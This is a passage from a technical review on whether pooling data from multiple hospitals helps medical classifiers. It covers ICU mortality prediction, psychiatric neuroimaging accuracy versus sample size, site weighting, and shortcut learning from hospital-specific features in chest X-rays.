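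The experiments used eICU, a public database of intensive-care records from 208 US hospitals. The task was to use data from patients' first 24 hours to predict which of them would die. These records are tables of measurements such as vital signs, so the results carry over to imaging only by analogy. The data came from the 12 hospitals that had more than 2,000 patient stays, with 1,500 training cases and 400 test cases from each. The experiments compared three models: logistic regression, a method that combines many decision trees, and a recurrent neural network, which processes measurements in time order.

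A hospital's AUC usually fell when the model was trained on another hospital's patients instead of its own. Switching to hospital 199's patients raised the AUC by 0.06 at hospital 73 and lowered it by 0.04 at hospital 338. Results also varied when a second hospital's data was added to the first's. With logistic regression, adding data from hospital 443 raised the AUC by 0.08 at hospital 243 and lowered it by 0.01 at hospital 420. Adding data can also create shortcuts, as Rhys Compton and colleagues found with chest X-rays.

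A hospital with 11 possible partners has 2,048 combinations to choose from, so trying them all is impractical. Shen and colleagues looked for a number that would predict which partners help. Their best measure, a distance score, uses a simple classifier trained to tell the hospital's patients from a possible partner's. The score is the classifier's average predicted probability that the partner's patients come from the partner. A score near 0.5 means that the two groups look alike, and a score near 1 means that they are easy to separate. The score needs little data, since 100 patients gave nearly the same ranking of distances as 2,000 (a correlation of 0.97).

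It is a weak predictor, however. Its correlation with the change in AUC was −0.30, so it accounts for about 9% of the variation between pairs of hospitals. That correlation also comes from training at one hospital and testing at another, rather than from adding one hospital's data to another's. The changes in AUC from these two procedures had a correlation of 0.47. Differences in the hospitals' age, sex and race distributions, or in their death rates, were even weaker predictors, and none had a significant correlation.

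Shen and colleagues then used the score to choose three partners for a hospital. The table gives the AUC for hospital 199 with logistic regression.

| Training data for hospital 199 | AUC |
|---|---|
| Its own patients | 0.842 |
| Plus the three closest hospitals | 0.855 |
| Plus a mixture of all the hospitals | 0.842 |
| Plus the three most distant hospitals | 0.826 |

The paper's text attributes both 0.855 and 0.826 to the "worst three" hospitals. This looks like a misprint, because the previous sentence reports that the closest three did best.

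The order is what the theory predicts, but the differences are small. Most of these hospitals had death rates of 5% to 10%, so a test set of 400 would include roughly 30 deaths and give an AUC of 0.84 a standard error of about 0.045. Shen and colleagues averaged over 25 combinations of models and data splits, which reduces the noise, but a difference of 0.01 to 0.02 is still uncertain. The results also depend on the model, since with the recurrent network, adding data from even the three most distant hospitals slightly improved results at hospital 443.

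An experiment outside medicine gives clearer evidence because it had far more data. Shen and colleagues predicted income from US census records, starting with 4,000 people from South Dakota and then adding 12,000 from California. Accuracy on South Dakotans fell by 2.5 to 3.5 percentage points for four of the five methods. On a test set drawn from all the sources, the same addition raised accuracy by about 1.3 points for one of those methods and 1.6 for another. Similarly, a company that sells a classifier to many hospitals may benefit from adding a site whose data would make the classifier less accurate at one particular hospital.

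Pooling did better in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025), a study that used models to predict deaths among 143,049 general-medicine patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Training on all seven hospitals raised the AUC by about 0.04 for both the academic and the community hospitals. Models trained at academic hospitals transferred to community hospitals, but not the reverse. A measure that gives the same distance in both directions would not show this difference.

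### When the goal is to help one group of patients

A hospital may want more data because its classifier works badly for some of its patients. In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) tested whether simple rules can identify which other hospital's data to add in that case. They used the same 12 hospitals, trained a classifier on 1,000 patients from one, added 1,000 from another, and measured the change in accuracy separately by race.

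To improve accuracy for a particular patient group, a hospital could pick the partner with the highest share of patients from that group, the partner with the largest number of them, or the partner whose patients in that group had the most similar records according to the distance score. None of these three rules had a statistically significant relationship with the change in the group's accuracy. At hospital 458, every partner improved accuracy overall and for white and Black patients, but nearly every partner made the model worse for patients whose race the records listed as "other".

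Part of this may be noise. Accuracy for some groups fell even when the added patients came from the same hospital, so a mismatch between hospitals can't explain those drops. Hospital 199 had 42 Black patients among 2,529, so a test set of 400 would contain about seven, and one extra error would change the accuracy for that group by 14 points. For Black patients, averaged across hospitals, the best partner raised accuracy by 4.2 points, the median partner raised it by 0.6, and the worst lowered it by 4.1. Choosing the best and worst of 11 noisy results would produce a similar spread even if the partners hardly differed. The experiment therefore shows that the rules are unreliable at the sample sizes hospitals typically have for minority groups, but not whether they would work with more data.

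Tan and colleagues found one quantity that tracked the results. They call it mean discrepancy, the gap between the share of a group that the model predicts will die and the share that does die. Partners that narrowed this gap tended to improve the group's accuracy. The link is partly arithmetic, because a model that predicts 12% deaths in a group where 5% die must be wrong about at least 7% of the group. Mean discrepancy is also not much use for choosing partners in advance. To calculate it, a hospital has to train a model with the partner's data and test it on its own labelled patients, and by then it could measure accuracy directly.

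### Similarity between scans

The nearest imaging counterpart to the distance score comes from an autism study. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *It's the Geometry, Not the Model*, used functional MRI from 16 sites and reduced each person's scan to 6,670 connection strengths between brain regions. At each site they found the ten patterns of connections that account for most of the differences between people. This step doesn't use the diagnoses, so a hospital could do it before anyone labels the scans. They then measured how much two sites' patterns overlap, from 0 for none to 1 for identical, and found an average of 0.195.

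Classifiers transferred better between sites with more overlap. The correlation between overlap and AUC was 0.42, somewhat stronger than for the intensive-care score, but it still leaves more than 80% of the variation unexplained. It remained barely significant (p = 0.044) after adjustment for differences in sample size, age, sex, share of patients and average connectivity. Like most of the intensive-care correlations, it comes from training at one site and testing at another, not from adding data.

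An experiment by Fan and colleagues may explain why such scores predict so little. They mathematically altered the data from the six largest sites while keeping its average and overall spread the same. When they changed the direction in the data that separates autistic people from controls, the AUC fell from about 0.63 to 0.53. Changing an unrelated direction by the same amount moved it by only 0.003. A small difference between sites can therefore matter more than a large one if it affects the diagnosis. A general distance score doesn't distinguish differences that affect the diagnosis from those that don't, and doing so takes labelled scans from the target hospital, which it doesn't have.

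Other imaging results also support choosing sites selectively. *On dataset transferability in medical image classification* (2024) compared datasets for pretraining and found that neither a dataset's size nor its similarity to the target predicted how well the final classifier worked. Diversity seemed to matter more, as supporters of pooling would expect. Automated methods for choosing whole datasets exist, but *Hierarchical Dataset Selection for High-Quality Data Sharing* (2025) reports gains for its method on images of digits and on DomainNet, a collection of drawings and photographs of everyday objects in different styles.

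Roy, Enam and colleagues (2025), in *Is Exchangeability better than I.I.D. to handle Data Distribution Shifts*, tested the effect of adding data on segmentation (outlining structures) in medical images, not on diagnosis. They started with microscope images of breast cancer tissue and gradually added images from a second collection. With standard training, performance on the original collection tended to fall as they added more. They attributed the fluctuations to differences in pixel brightness between the collections, measured by a KL divergence of 0.72 after adding a quarter of the second collection, 0.30 after half and 0.32 after all of it. But they proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and three points are too few to show that brightness would have predicted them.

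*Multi-Source Multi-View Graph Domain Adaptation with Hyperbolic Residual Encoding* (2026) compares training on either of two sites alone with pooling both, using six existing methods for detecting depression from functional MRI. In tests on seven other sites, pooling gave the best accuracy for only one of the six methods and the best AUC for two.

This comparison favors the single sites because it picks the better one after the test. A hospital choosing blindly would, on average, get the mean of the two sites' AUCs, and pooling beat that mean for four of the six methods. A hospital that knew the second site was better would have beaten pooling with four of the six methods by choosing that site. Choosing therefore helps if the hospital can identify the right site, which the distance scores do poorly.

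### Weighting sites by their reliability

A hospital can give each site a weight instead of accepting or rejecting it outright. In *Transfer Learning for Linear Discriminant Analysis with a Shared Classification Signal*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) worked out how large each weight should be. They define the disease signal at a site as the difference between its average patient and its average control, and model it as a part that all sites share plus a random deviation specific to that site. A site gets less weight if its deviation is large or if it has few patients. This is the same trade-off between bias and sample size, with the deviations treated as random and estimated from the data.

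The test used functional MRI from 310 people at four sites in ADHD-200, a public dataset on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Each site in turn was the target. The table gives accuracy averaged over five settings for the number of brain measurements the classifier used. The weighted column is for the version of the method that lets sites differ in how their measurements vary together.

| Target site | Its own training cases | Own data only | All sites pooled | Sites weighted |
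|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site 1 | 115 | 66.8% | 68.0% | 72.5% |
| Site 2 | 60 | 54.2% | 57.5% | 64.5% |
| Site 3 | 28 | 59.3% | 60.7% | 71.8% |
| Site 4 | 47 | 55.2% | 54.9% | 60.3% |

Plain pooling beat the site's own data in 16 of the 20 combinations of site and setting, usually by a small margin. Weighting beat both in all 20. These sites have far less data than the stroke hospital, which has 2,000 scans, so the hospital could rely more on its own data and would probably gain less from other sites. In the Mayo Clinic results, 30,000 local X-rays were enough to improve one pretrained network on some tasks, which also suggests that local data becomes hard to beat as a site collects more of it.

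Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on 612 people at four sites in a Parkinson's disease study. Pooling beat the site's own data in 14 of 20 combinations. The version of the weighting in the table scored about 50% at two of the four sites, no better than guessing between two equally common classes. A version that assumes measurements vary together in the same way everywhere reached 62% to 68% at those two sites. On each dataset, one version beat both pooling and local data throughout, but it was not the same version. A hospital would have to test both on its own labelled scans to find out which suits its patients.

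## The case that falling accuracy corrects inflated results

Some researchers argue that a classifier built on a few dozen similar patients often scores too high, and that pooling lowers its accuracy because a larger, more varied dataset brings the score closer to the truth. Researchers who choose among sites usually take the same drop as a sign that the added data did harm. Suppose the stroke hospital reads about one classifier that was 90% accurate with 80 patients and another that was 70% accurate with 2,000 patients from many hospitals. If the first score was inflated, the hospital should not conclude from the lower figure that the extra sites made the second classifier worse.

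Most of the evidence comes from psychiatry, where early attempts to diagnose conditions such as schizophrenia, autism and depression from brain scans used very few patients.

### Accuracy and sample size in published studies

Schnack and Kahn (2016), in *Detecting Neuroimaging Biomarkers for Psychiatric Disorders*, plotted the accuracy of published schizophrenia classifiers based on structural MRI against the size of each study. The best studies with up to about 50 patients and 50 controls reached 90% or more. The best accuracy fell steadily as studies grew, to below 70% with more than 150 people in each group.

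The larger of two similar functional MRI experiments on autism also had lower accuracy. It reached 60% with 964 people from 16 sites, while the smaller reached 79% with 80 people, according to *A Framework for Comparison and Interpretation of Machine Learning Classifiers* (Dong, Batalle and Deprez, 2025). For depression, *Functional connectivity signatures of major depressive disorder* (Gallo, El-Gazzar and colleagues, 2023) cites accuracies of up to 95% in small datasets. The study's own classifiers averaged 61% on two large collections, one with 2,338 people from 25 cohorts and the other with 1,039 people from 23.

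*Using Machine Learning and Structural Neuroimaging to Detect First Episode Psychosis* reports a correlation between sample size and accuracy of −0.41 across structural MRI studies of established schizophrenia and −0.59 across studies of people in their first psychotic episode, after leaving out one outlier. Berisha, Krantsevich and colleagues (2021), in *Digital medicine and the curse of dimensionality*, found the same pattern among 51 classifiers that detect Alzheimer's disease or other cognitive impairment from speech recordings.

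The correlation between sample size and accuracy differs between disorders. In *Deep learning applications for the classification of psychiatric disorders using neuroimaging data*, Quaak, van de Mortel and colleagues (2021) reviewed 57 multi-layer neural network classifiers and found an overall rank correlation of −0.32 (p = 0.02). Within disorders it was −0.42 for autism (p = 0.05), 0.02 for schizophrenia and +0.43 for ADHD, and only the autism figure came close to statistical significance. The schizophrenia studies tended to be smaller and more accurate than the autism studies, which would produce a negative overall correlation even if size had no effect within either disorder.

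The ADHD result also contradicts an earlier analysis by Neuhaus and Popescu, which Flint, Cearns and colleagues (2021) summarise in *Systematic misestimation of machine learning performance in neuroimaging studies of depression*. That analysis found correlations between sample size and accuracy of −0.43 for ADHD, −0.34 for schizophrenia and −0.32 for depression. Larger samples therefore seem to go with lower accuracy in most reviews, but the relationship is weak, and the result for a given disorder can depend on which studies the reviewers include.

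### Uniform patients

Schnack and Kahn's main explanation is that small studies recruit patients who resemble one another. A team that needs 30 people with schizophrenia can insist on a narrow age range and a short illness. A team that needs 300 has to relax its criteria, and its patients will differ more in age, medication and how the illness affects their brains.

They built a simple mathematical model of this. A classifier gives each person a score. The scores of patients and of controls each follow a bell curve of the same width σ, and the centres of the two curves are a distance Δ apart. The effect size d is Δ/σ. (It has nothing to do with the distance between sites in Ben-David's theorem.) If the threshold lies halfway between the two centres, the classifier is right about everyone whose score does not stray more than Δ/2 in the wrong direction, so

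accuracy = Φ(d/2)

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. At d = 2, accuracy is Φ(1), or 84%. At d = 0.8, which psychologists conventionally call a large effect, it is only 66%. A difference between groups can be highly significant and still be of little use for diagnosing individuals.

Suppose there are two groups of patients, A and B. In each group the illness alters 100 brain features, 50 of which are the same in both groups. Each altered feature shifts by 0.2 standard deviations, and the noise is independent across features. The effect sizes follow from the method in the paper's appendix, *Derivation of the heterogeneous sample model*.

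A classifier trained on group A gives a weight of 1 to each of A's 100 features. In group A the shifts add up to 100 × 0.2 = 20, while the noise adds up to √100 = 10 because independent errors partly cancel. This gives an effect size of d = 2 and an accuracy of 84%. In group B only the 50 shared features differ between patients and controls, so the shifts add up to 10. The noise is still 10 because the classifier also adds up the 50 features that are unaffected in B. This gives d = 1 and an accuracy of 69%.

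If the developers train on both groups together, the 50 shared features keep a weight of 1. The 100 features that matter in only one group get a weight of ½, because they help classify only half of the patients. In either group, the shifts now add up to (50 + 50 × ½) × 0.2 = 15. The noise is √(50 + 100 × ¼) = 8.66, which gives d = 1.73 and an accuracy of 81%.

| Classifier | Accuracy in group A | Accuracy in group B | Average |
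|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on A only | 84% | 69% | 77% |
| Trained on B only | 69% | 84% | 77% |
| Trained on both | 81% | 81% | 81% |

In general, if the two groups share a fraction f of their features, applying a classifier trained on one group to the other multiplies d by f, and pooling multiplies it by √((1 + f)/2). For anyone who has to diagnose both groups, the pooled classifier is four percentage points more accurate on average and twelve points more accurate in the group that the small study left out. A journal reader who compared the small study's 84% with the pooled study's 81% would think that the added data had made the classifier worse.

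But for a hospital that only treats group A, the three-point loss is real, because 84% was the correct accuracy for that narrow population. Schnack and Kahn's model therefore supports the third view only when the target population is broader than the original sample. The model also leaves out estimation error, which would favour pooling for a hospital with few cases.

The model doesn't easily account for the whole fall in accuracy in the schizophrenia studies. To draw a curve that follows the published results, Schnack and Kahn assumed that every additional 50 patients form a new group that shares no features with the others (f = 0). With four such groups, or 200 patients, accuracy falls to 69%. But from studies that had tested a classifier on a second sample, they estimated f at about 0.6 for the smaller studies and 0.95 for a large one. If f is 0.6, accuracy starts at 84% and can't fall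 below about 78%, however many groups a study pools. These estimates come from only three studies, but they suggest that something besides differences among patients pushed accuracy below 70% in the larger studies.

Schnack and Kahn note that Alzheimer's classifiers seem to stay accurate as samples grow from very small to very large, and attribute this to a more precise definition of the disease. A fresh stroke is also fairly well defined and often visible on the scan, so the hospital should probably expect a smaller drop in accuracy from mixed patients than psychiatrists have found. However, when Gallo and colleagues separated depression patients on medication from those without it to make the groups more uniform, average accuracy was 62%, almost the same as for everyone together.

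### Chance, and which results reach print

Flint and colleagues showed that small studies can report very high accuracy even when their patients are no more alike than those in large ones. They had structural MRI from 1,868 people, half of them with depression, and a standard classifier trained on this data was 61% accurate. To simulate small studies, they drew 1,000 random samples of every size from 4 to 150 people, then trained and tested a classifier on each sample by leaving out one person at a time. Accuracy ranged from 10% to 95% with 20 people and from 35% to 81% with 100. A dummy classifier that guessed without using the scans showed the same pattern.

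They also tested whether small training sets or small test sets caused the inflation, and found that small test sets did. When they tested every classifier on 300 people, they saw no systematic inflation, even in classifiers trained on a handful of people. When they trained one classifier on 1,254 people and tested it on random groups of 20, its accuracy ranged from 35% to 95% and was at least 70% in 30% of the groups.

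If a classifier's true accuracy is p and the test has N people, the sampling error in its measured accuracy has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/N). For a classifier whose true accuracy is 85%, 95% of tests on 50 people would measure it to within about 10 points. With the 400 test scans that the stroke hospital could set aside from its 2,000, the margin is about 3.5 points.

Chance makes some scores too low and others too high, so by itself it wouldn't make small studies look better on average. It does so when researchers and journals are less likely to publish disappointing results. Suppose the true accuracy is 61% and journals publish only results of 70% or more. About 28% of studies with 20 test patients would be published, and their average reported accuracy would be 74%. Fewer than 1% of studies with 200 test patients would be published.

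*Using Machine Learning and Structural Neuroimaging to Detect First Episode Psychosis* offers some evidence of such a filter. Its funnel plot, a chart of each study's result against its size, is significantly lopsided. Without a filter, the results of small studies should scatter evenly on both sides of the average. Publication bias could make the plot lopsided, but so could Schnack and Kahn's explanation that small studies recruit patients who are easier to classify. Reviewers can also filter results themselves. *The diagnostic performance of machine learning*, a meta-analysis of depression classifiers based on functional MRI, used the best result from articles that tested several models on the same data.

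But chance and selective publication can't easily explain the most impressive results. If the true accuracy of autism classifiers were 60%, fewer than one in 200 studies of 80 people would reach 79% by luck, and accuracies above 90% would be even rarer.

### Tuning on the test patients

Researchers can also inflate a score by letting the test data influence how they build the classifier. A functional MRI scan yields thousands of connection strengths, and researchers commonly keep only those that differ most between patients and controls. If they use the whole dataset to choose, they will keep some connections that differ only by chance in the test set. Those connections raise the classifier's score on the test set but don't help it classify new people. To avoid this, researchers have to repeat the selection in every round of cross-validation, using only the training data.

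Quaak and colleagues suspected this problem in several of the studies they reviewed. One study reached 93.6% accuracy on ABIDE, a public collection of brain scans of autistic people and controls, but had apparently used the whole dataset to select 1,000 connections. Most other teams using ABIDE reached 65% to 71%, with very different methods. The study had more than 1,000 participants, so a large sample doesn't protect against the error. When Quaak and colleagues removed nine studies with doubtful testing, the correlation between size and accuracy strengthened from −0.32 to −0.42, so this kind of leak can't be its main cause. *Multimodal Machine Learning Approaches to Detect Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder (ADHD)*, a recent review, reports that researchers still frequently selected features before they split the data.

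The Language Log blog post *When more data makes things worse…* illustrates over-tuning in its simplest form by fitting a simple classifier to simulated groups of 50 to 800 people, each with 50 random features. The features contained no information, yet the classifier seemed to perform better on smaller groups, because with 50 adjustable weights it can fit 50 people almost perfectly. The simulation exaggerates the problem by scoring the classifier on the same people it was fitted to, which careful researchers avoid. The post concludes that a drop in reported accuracy with more subjects is a reason to collect more data.

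Over-tuning can also happen without any leak. Schnack and Kahn describe an earlier schizophrenia study of theirs in which they kept only the 10% of brain features with the largest weights. Accuracy in cross-validation rose to 86.8%, but on patients from a separate sample it stayed at about 69%. In the same study, they removed the striatum, a deep brain region that some older antipsychotic drugs alter. Accuracy fell by four points in the original sample, where half the patients took those drugs, but hardly changed in the separate sample, where only 8% did. Part of the original accuracy had therefore come from detecting the medication.

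Competitions with a hidden test set rule out most of these problems, because entrants can't tune on the answers and the organisers rank every submission. *ADHD-200 Global Competition* (Brown, Sidhu and colleagues, 2012) describes one in which 21 teams trained on 776 people and predicted whether another 197 had one of two types of ADHD or no ADHD. By comparison, twelve earlier studies that used functional MRI to diagnose psychiatric illnesses had a median of 39 participants. The most accurate entry, from Brown and colleagues, reached 62.5% without using the scans, relying only on age, sex, handedness, IQ and the site where each person was scanned. In a 2018 competition on depression, 49 teams trained classifiers on structural MRI. Flint and colleagues report that the results were between 60% and 65%, compared with 80% or more in many smaller studies.

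### Unreliable diagnoses

Psychiatric labels are themselves uncertain, and this limits the accuracy that any classifier can appear to have. Let κ (kappa) be the chance-corrected agreement between two clinicians. Schnack and Kahn treat (1 − κ)/2 as the share of wrong labels. A classifier that is right about the true diagnosis with probability acc₀ appears to be right when both it and the label are right, or when both are wrong. Adding the two cases gives

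measured accuracy = κ · acc₀ + (1 − κ)/2

Field trials of the psychiatric manual DSM-5 found κ between 0.46 and 0.56 for schizophrenia and bipolar disorder. By this formula, a perfect classifier would score between 73% and 78%. Clinicians agree much more when they use a structured interview, as many researchers do, so the limit in research studies is probably nearer 90%.

The formula sets the limit for a perfect classifier somewhat too low. Two clinicians disagree in (1 − κ)/2 of cases when half of the people are ill, but only one of them is wrong in each disagreement. If both make mistakes equally often and independently, each is wrong in (1 − √κ)/2 of cases, and the limit rises to between 84% and 87%. Their errors may also depend on the image, for example if they most often mislabel mild cases, which are probably also the hardest to classify.

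Measured accuracy can fall as a dataset grows if the added sites diagnose less carefully, because their labels are less reliable. A classifier that is truly right 80% of the time would score 74% against labels with κ = 0.8 and 65% against labels with κ = 0.5. The lower score is further from the truth here. The stroke hospital would see the same effect if it tested a good classifier on scans from a hospital that counts old strokes.

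### Comparisons between studies and within them

Evidence about adding data has to come from comparisons in which little else changes. A small published study and a large one differ in patients, scanners, methods and chance of being published. Schnack and Kahn's plot, the two autism experiments and all the correlations above are comparisons between studies, so they can't show that more data lowers accuracy. In the autism example, Dong and colleagues tested five kinds of classifier on 870 people from ABIDE, and all were about 70% accurate, so much of the drop from 79% to 60% came from something other than sample size.

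A study can show the effect of adding data if the researchers train one classifier on less data and another on more, then test both on the same patients. Flint and colleagues did this with their 300 test patients, and accuracy stopped improving at about 30 training cases but did not fall. Su, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi‐Site Transfer Classification of Major Depressive Disorder*, drew random subsets of different sizes from functional MRI scans of 3,335 people and found that accuracy rose with subset size. As in Ye and colleagues' scaling study, though, the extra people came from the same mixture of sites, so neither experiment tests the effect of adding a new site.

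Some of the experiments in earlier sections did add sites. In the schizophrenia study, accuracy at unseen sites rose as the number of training sites increased. In ADHD-200, training on plainly pooled data beat training on a site's own data in 16 of 20 comparisons. Within psychiatric imaging studies, adding data has mostly raised accuracy or left it unchanged, and the large drops appear in comparisons between studies. This is good evidence that the small studies overstated their accuracy.

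A drop in accuracy isn't necessarily a correction. When Shen and colleagues added Californians to their census data, accuracy on the same kind of South Dakotan test cases fell by several points. The earlier figure can't have been inflated by a lucky or uniform test set, since both classifiers were tested on the same population.

### When the added data really is worse

Large datasets may also contain poorer scans, and Schnack and Kahn acknowledge that this could explain part of the fall in accuracy. Their formula doesn't separate this effect from that of a more varied patient group. Doubling the noise in a classifier's scores halves d and lowers accuracy from 84% to 69%, the same drop as when patients share only half of their features. Pooling can recover much of the accuracy lost to mixed patients, because the classifier learns the features of both groups. It helps less with noisy scans,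 because the disease signal in each scan is weaker, and a classifier trained on a thousand of them will still be less reliable on the next one.

Image quality can greatly affect a classifier's accuracy. Schnack and Kahn cite a study that scanned the same people with schizophrenia and the same controls at 3 tesla and at 7 tesla, which usually gives finer detail. The classifier was 67% accurate with the 3-tesla scans and 77% accurate with the 7-tesla scans. Because the participants were the same, neither patient selection nor sample size can explain the gap.

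Su and colleagues found something similar in their depression data. After they removed what they called very messy scans, from 1.5-tesla machines and older scanning protocols, accuracy on the rest was higher than on the full dataset. But this also removed those scans from the test, so the classifier may have done better only because the remaining scans were easier to read, not because the messy ones had harmed its training. Checking this would require testing the classifiers trained with and without the messy scans on the same good scans and on the same bad ones.

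Poor scans are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Gallo and colleagues used the same methods to tell men from women and reached 73% to 81% accuracy, compared with 61% for depression. The scans contained enough information for one task, so at least part of the difficulty lies in depression itself or in its diagnosis. However, sex may leave a stronger signal in the brain than depression does, and noise would obscure a weak signal more than a strong one.

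### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent large studies of depression support the lower figures. *Classification of major depressive disorder using vertex-wise brain sulcal depth* (Goya-Maldonado, Erwin-Grabner and colleagues, 2025) used structural MRI from 7,012 people at 31 sites in the ENIGMA consortium. Its two classifiers, one of them a deep neural network, used detailed maps of the thickness and folding of the brain's surface. The table compares their results with those of the two large functional MRI studies. Gallo and colleagues trained on one of their collections and tested on the other, so the test sites were unseen.

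| Depression study | People | Scans | Accuracy when the test includes the training sites | Accuracy at unseen sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallo and colleagues | 3,377 | Functional MRI | 61% on average | 53–56% |
| Goya-Maldonado and colleagues | 7,012 | Structural MRI | 55–58% | 51–53% |
| Su and colleagues | 3,335 | Functional MRI | 66% | 62% |

An earlier ENIGMA study of depression reached 62% accuracy when the test included the training sites, but this fell to 52% after harmonisation, and guessing would score about 50%. Some of the 62% probably came from differences between sites, although harmonisation may also have removed some of the disease signal. The same harmonisation method made little difference in the functional MRI data that Gallo and colleagues used.

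Su and colleagues also tried training on all sites but one and then fine-tuning on that site's own patients, which raised average accuracy to 66.8%. The 70.1% in their abstract comes from stopping the fine-tuning at each site after whichever pass through the data gave the highest validation accuracy. The difference of more than three points is a modest case of over-tuning in a study with thousands of participants, and 66.8% is the better estimate of accuracy for a new patient.

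Autism classifiers typically reach 70% to 72% accuracy on ABIDE. Dong and colleagues got 72.2% from their best method, which combined several networks, and 70.1% from a much simpler classifier, but the difference was not significant. Accuracy varies widely between the contributing sites, and the average also depends on which scans researchers exclude for head movement.

Schizophrenia fits the third view less well. Two studies that Quaak and colleagues reviewed reached 83% and 85% accuracy with functional MRI from 1,100 people at seven sites, though the researchers seem to have selected some features using the whole sample. *Identifying transdiagnostic neurobiomarkers for precision major psychiatric disorders via machine learning*, a 2025 review, describes a multi-centre functional MRI study with more than 80% accuracy. The 70% limit in Schnack and Kahn's plot applied to structural scans and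 the methods of the time.

Reported figures for structural MRI are even higher. *Machine learning-based morphological brain analysis in schizophrenia and unaffected siblings* (2026) reports that AUCs now frequently exceed 0.85 to 0.90, that one group of methods has reached 98.9% accuracy, and that large multi-site collections such as COBRE contributed to the improvement. But in Quaak and colleagues' review, the studies that used COBRE alone had at most 72 patients each, and the two with the highest accuracies, 98% and 99.3%, were the ones in which the reviewers suspected that information from the test patients had leaked into training. Results near 99% on such small samples need to be tested on patients from other hospitals before they are treated as evidence that schizophrenia is an exception to the pattern.

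## Whether pooled models learn to recognise the hospital

Pooling can raise a classifier's AUC without making it better at reading scans, because a network can learn to recognise the hospital and give higher scores to all patients from the one where disease is more common. In Glocker and colleagues' experiment with men and women, site and label were completely linked. The link is weaker across real hospitals, but often strong enough to affect the result.

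### How a difference in prevalence becomes a shortcut

*When More is Less* (Compton, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares public collections of chest X-rays. Pneumonia labels appear on 6.82% of the X-rays in MIMIC, from a hospital in Boston, and on 1.31% of those in the collection from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland. The odds of a pneumonia label are about 1 to 14 in MIMIC and 1 to 75 at NIH, so knowing the hospital alone changes the odds about 5.5-fold.

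A network can use this difference because X-rays show signs of where they were taken, such as the metal markers that technicians place beside the patient. If a developer combines the two collections, about 92% of the pneumonia cases but only 68% of the X-rays come from MIMIC, so any feature typical of MIMIC images also predicts pneumonia, a link that neither collection contains on its own.

Training then favours using the link. The loss is lowest when the score equals the patient's actual chance of having the disease, and Bayes' rule gives that chance as

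odds of disease = odds at that hospital × strength of the evidence in the image

The strength of an image's evidence is how many times more common its findings are in sick patients than in healthy ones. Suppose an X-ray shows a hazy patch that is 20 times more common in patients with pneumonia than in patients without it. In MIMIC, the patch raises the odds of pneumonia from 0.073 to 0.073 × 20 = 1.46, a probability of 59%. At NIH, it raises them from 0.013 to 0.013 × 20 = 0.26, a probability of 21%.

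The lower score is accurate as long as NIH's patients and labels stay the same, because about 21 of every 100 such patients there have pneumonia. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, point out that ordinary training matches scores to each group's prevalence. This causes problems when doctors apply one cut-off to both hospitals. At 50%, for example, they would treat the Boston patient and miss the Maryland patient with identical lungs. At a hospital that contributed no training data, the network still responds to features of the scanner, but those features no longer reliably indicate how common pneumonia is.

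### Pneumonia in New York, Maryland and Indiana

The best-known example is *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), which used 158,323 chest X-rays from NIH, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia labels were more common at Mount Sinai (34.2%) than at NIH (1.2%) or in Indiana (1.0%). Zech and colleagues trained one network on NIH data, one on Mount Sinai data and one on both, and kept the Indiana data for testing.

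| Training data | AUC, NIH and Mount Sinai together | AUC, Mount Sinai | AUC, NIH | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.773 | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.862 | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.815 |

Within each hospital, the pooled network did about as well as the network trained on that hospital alone. Pooling looks much more successful on the joint test set, but most of the joint AUC comes from comparing Mount Sinai patients with NIH patients. A program that ignored the images and ranked patients only by hospital would reach an AUC of 0.861 on that set.

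The pooled network scored 0.815 in Indiana, while the two single-hospital networks scored 0.725 and 0.756, so pooling may have helped at the unseen hospitals. Zech and colleagues instead compare the 0.815 with the pooled network's joint score of 0.931 and conclude that it failed to generalise, but the joint score was inflated, which makes it a worse comparison. The gain from pooling is uncertain because the Indiana data contained only 39 pneumonia cases, and the confidence interval for the pooled network runs from 0.745 to 0.885.

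In a second experiment, Zech and colleagues isolated the effect of prevalence by drawing five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. Only the split of pneumonia cases between the hospitals changed. The column for sorting by hospital is calculated from these prevalences.

| Pneumonia at NIH | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | AUC from sorting by hospital alone | Network's AUC, both hospitals together | Network's AUC, Indiana |
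|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The joint AUC rises as the hospitals become more different, while the Indiana AUC falls. With 39 cases, no single Indiana figure is reliable, but the pattern holds in both directions. It is also good evidence of a causal effect, because the five training sets were the same size, came from the same two hospitals and had the same overall prevalence.

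Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the source of an X-ray. It was correct for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images and about 96% of Indiana's. The metal markers were especially useful, but removing them would not have hidden the source. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

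Shortcuts of this kind can also arise inside one hospital. Another network told apart portable X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards and in its emergency department without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's files had inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand. A stroke hospital that trains only on its own 2,000 scans could have the same problem if its sickest patients go to a particular scanner.

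Part of the gap in prevalence came from labelling. The software that labelled Mount Sinai's X-rays counted a case as positive even when the radiologist only raised pneumonia as a possibility. A network that raises its scores for Mount Sinai images is therefore partly learning how the software labels cases, and its scores will be too high even for new patients at Mount Sinai.

### Four X-ray collections and 108 comparisons

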